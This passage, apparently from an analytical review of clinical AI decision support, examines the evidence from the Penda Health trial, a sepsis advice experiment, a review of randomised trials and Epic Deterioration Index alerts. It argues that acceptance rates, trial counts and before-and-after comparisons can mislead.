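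The raw rate of treatment failure was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. As a hypothetical example, if a tool cut failures by a quarter, the rate might fall from 4% to 3% at clinic A and from 1% to 0.75% at clinic B. If 1,000 of the 1,400 patients in the tool group were at A, 33 of the 1,400 would have a treatment failure. If only 400 of the 1,400 comparison patients were at A, 26 of the 1,400 would. The tool would look harmful overall although it helped at both clinics. Michigan Public's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures is therefore a little misleading, because the figure describes the adjusted odds and not the number of failures.

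A panel reviewed 2,000 visits and again found better notes, with clinicians who had the tool more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the specific practices they checked, such as prescribing antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small. For example, the analysis of antibiotics for fever included only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost four cents per patient to run.

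The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failure is so rare in primary care. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so it had less room to improve than many clinics. Clinicians were given no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool in the months before the trial.

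Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. A clinical officer described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such an early diagnosis might matter a great deal to the child without affecting whether his cold got better in two weeks.

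The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought clinicians were justified in how far they followed the advice in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians at Penda often seem to have missed out on useful advice by following only part of it.

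### Physicians who improved on poor advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a program whose advice was much less reliable in the cases that mattered. The program looks at similar past patients and recommends the combination of fluids and vasopressors that had the lowest death rate among them.

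Across the records of 6,928 patients, the program's recommendations seemed better than the treatment doctors had given. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems or when very different treatments all looked plausible. A hospital that saw only the overall result would not know that the program was weakest in the cases where doctors were most likely to want help.

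The researchers then tested 228 American critical care physicians on vignettes based on six complex patients. Five experts, who had not seen the program's advice, had scored every possible treatment for each patient. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest score. Each physician received no advice on one randomly chosen case and the same type of advice on all the others.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
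|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the less direct kinds of advice to protect physicians from the program's mistakes, because they leave more of the reasoning to the physician, but the results did not support this.

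Physicians who received a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. To find out why, the researchers examined how close each decision was to the advice. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan counted as adjacent if it matched the recommendation for one treatment and was one step away for the other. For example, the program might recommend more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, and the physician might give the vasopressor but less than a litre of fluid.

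When the advice was poor, 38.8% of decisions were adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% when physicians decided on the same cases without seeing it. When the advice was good, 21.3% of decisions were adjacent to it, compared with 48.7% without it. With poor advice, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this pattern "advice adaptation". They suggest that a surprising recommendation makes physicians reconsider the case and move partway towards the recommendation. One participant spent more time thinking because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven participants wrote anything similar, though five of them were in the group that saw one recommendation. The pattern resembles the "negotiation" in the earlier think-aloud study.

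With only six cases, part of the result may reflect where the program's mistakes happened to fall on the grid. If the best treatment was often one step away from a poor recommendation, moving towards the advice would have brought physicians closer to the best treatment, whether or not they noticed that the advice was poor. A recommendation that was wrong in the opposite direction could have moved them further from it. Physicians were also about as likely to copy a poor recommendation exactly as a good one, which suggests that they could not always tell the difference.

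The experts' scores are a proxy for patients' survival, and the experts often found more than one treatment equally good. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, with no patient to examine. About one in seven people on the researchers' contact lists took part. The participants were mostly from academic hospitals and may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

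Hospitals and researchers often judge decision support by how many recommendations clinicians accept, partly because software can count this automatically. But a tool can help clinicians even when they accept few of its recommendations, and pushing them to accept more can lead to worse decisions. In the sepsis experiment, physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment only 26.8% of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, the share of optimal decisions would have fallen from 56.3% to 31.8%, below the 47.1% physicians achieved with no tool.

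A high acceptance rate can also overstate a tool's influence, because some clinicians would have chosen the same treatment anyway. Even without advice, physicians in the experiment chose the program's recommended treatment 8% of the time. The overlap would be much larger in simpler cases, where doctors and software both follow the guidelines. The position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly against evaluating clinical AI mainly by clinicians' trust, acceptance and reliance.

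Counting partial acceptance separately would help, but its meaning depends on the quality of the advice. Partly following the advice seems to have helped the sepsis physicians, who often received poor advice. At Penda, where the advice was mostly good, the expert panel usually thought clinicians should have responded differently. Acceptance figures are hard to interpret unless someone judges both the advice and the final decision.

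Penda's "left in red" rate has the same weakness, because it uses the model's output as the standard. A clinician who rejects a red alert for a good reason scores the same as one who dismisses it unread. The rate was still useful to Penda, whose staff had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. It would be riskier at a clinic that had not reviewed its alerts, especially if managers used the rate to rank clinicians.

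A better measure would compare the clinician's plans before and after the advice, with independent experts judging which was better. That takes more work than counting clicks, and asking clinicians to commit to a plan first could change how they respond to the advice. A hospital could do it for a sample of cases.

### What a count of successful trials can show

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classified 40 (74%) as positive. The tools tested included chatbots for patients and software that spots polyps during colonoscopy. For tools that predict outcomes or support decisions, the reviewers report 10 of 14 trials as positive in their discussion but 11 of 15 in their results, with a breakdown that adds up to 16.

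They noticed that the neutral or mixed trials in this group frequently delivered the software's output as interruptive alerts, whereas some of the most successful tools were part of an established routine. One of the alert trials, by Wright and colleagues, covered 288,832 clinical interactions and tested software that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records. The software found 4.6 times as many as usual practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

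The reviewers contrast it with a trial by Dean and colleagues of a tool for emergency departments. Among 6,848 patients with pneumonia, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. Fewer deaths matter far more than an accepted alert, but the reviewers rated the trial as having a high risk of bias. Their other main example, a trial by Manz and colleagues, had a low risk of bias. Prompts based on a model's predictions raised the share of patients with a recorded conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. The prompts changed what clinicians did, but a recorded conversation does not by itself mean that a patient's health improved.

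Counting the positive trials weights them all equally, although they measured different things. A trial in which 20 resident physicians' diagnoses became more accurate counts the same as one that cut therapists' administrative time from 69 hours to 14. Ten of the 14 trials were positive, but they could show ten different kinds of benefit, few of which concern whether patients recover.

Counting trials as positive or neutral also treats a lack of evidence as a lack of effect. Suppose a tool cuts complications from 10% to 8%, and researchers run ten trials with 1,000 patients in each group. Each trial has only about a 35% chance of a statistically significant result. On average, three or four would count as positive and the rest as neutral, although the tool works equally well in all ten. The Kenyan trial would also count as neutral, although its results are compatible with a large reduction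 in failures. But researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would raise the share of positive trials in any review. Only 16 of the 54 trials had a low risk of bias.

The pattern involving alerts is also less consistent than the reviewers suggest. One neutral trial tested a digital treatment for workers with back pain, which doesn't depend on clinicians answering alerts. Another gave clinicians a risk score as extra information about surgical patients, and the clinicians' predictions of complications did not significantly improve. To know whether interruption causes failure, one would also have to count the successful tools that interrupt people. Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the role of workflow by comparing trials, and that no trial in the review tested it directly. They add that the five trials with the clearest signs of alert fatigue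 all took place in American academic centres.

### Alerts that go straight to a response team

A New Jersey health system introduced automatic alerts at 11 hospitals based on the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for patients whose condition may be getting worse. In a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients before and after the change, 23,132 in all. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk.

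*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates a patient's EDI score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the EHR. If the score rises above 60, the software sends a message directly to the rapid response team's mobile devices. It sends nothing if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or if there has been a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. These exclusions remove some of the redundant alerts that annoyed clinicians elsewhere.

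The teams attended 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays after the change, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care. The index they used is not especially accurate. In one comparison of early warning tools, it had an AUC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of an older score that uses no AI.

A comparison over time can't establish that the alerts drove the reduction in deaths, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the EHR. Andy Anderson, the health system's chief medical and quality officer, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that teams were organised to help patients at risk as the system was introduced. The researchers credit the whole package, and a senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

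A rough calculation also suggests that the extra calls were not the only cause of the reduction in deaths. An 18% reduction in odds from a starting death rate of 23.1% would bring the rate to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Response teams attended 12.2 more patients per 100. If those visits explained the whole reduction, they would have prevented about one death for every four extra patients seen, which is a very large benefit for a bedside assessment. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway could also have helped.

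The high-risk group may have changed as well. Patients entered it based on a score that uses nurses' assessments. If training led nurses to record more signs of trouble, more patients with milder illness could have crossed the threshold, and the group's death rate would have fallen even if nobody's care improved. Risk adjustment may not fully correct for this.

Researchers can get stronger evidence from a tool already in use. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same score on four wards of an academic hospital using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 61 is probably about as ill as one who scores 59, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is likely to come from the response to the alert. The method provides less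 evidence about patients far from the threshold. It also can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the joint nurse and physician response, because both began at the same score.

A randomised trial of another early warning system gives some reason to doubt that an alert has to summon a team. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. The system estimates nurses' concern about a patient from their record-keeping patterns and displays the risk in the EHR as low, increased or high. Epic's first sepsis model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, but its alerts often went to the people who already had them, whereas passing nurses' concern on to physicians may give them new information.

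### How far workflow explains the results

None of these trials randomly varied the workflow while keeping the model the same. Agweyu and colleagues compared AI Consult with no AI Consult, so their results show the combined effect of the model, timing, colours and instructions. The New Jersey hospitals changed even more things at once.

Penda's change from a button to automatic checks is not a clean test of workflow, because the model (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) and its instructions changed as well. Usage figures can't show whether the workflow change helped, because the new version ran at every visit whether or not the clinician paid attention. The first month is more informative. Clinicians had a tool that appeared at the right step and needed no click, yet they left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Slow responses from the tool could explain some of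 this, but the result suggests that good placement in the workflow is not enough unless someone also persuades clinicians that the advice is worth acting on.

The sepsis experiment comes closest to isolating one part of fit. It kept the model and the patients the same and randomly varied only the form of the advice, so the gap of 13 percentage points between a recommendation and a list of options to avoid is good evidence that presentation affects decisions. However, the two forms contained different information, and the experiment did not include interruptions, staff shortages or slow computers.

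Penda could run the missing comparison fairly easily by giving every clinician the same current model and instructions, then randomly assigning half to automatic checks and half to the button. If the treatment error rate were 50% with the button and 47% with automatic checks, experts would have to rate about 4,300 visits in each group, or 8,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The true number would be somewhat higher because visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other. The total would be more than the 5,666 visits that physicians rated in 2025, but far fewer than the 139,000 patients Mateen thinks a trial of treatment failure would need.
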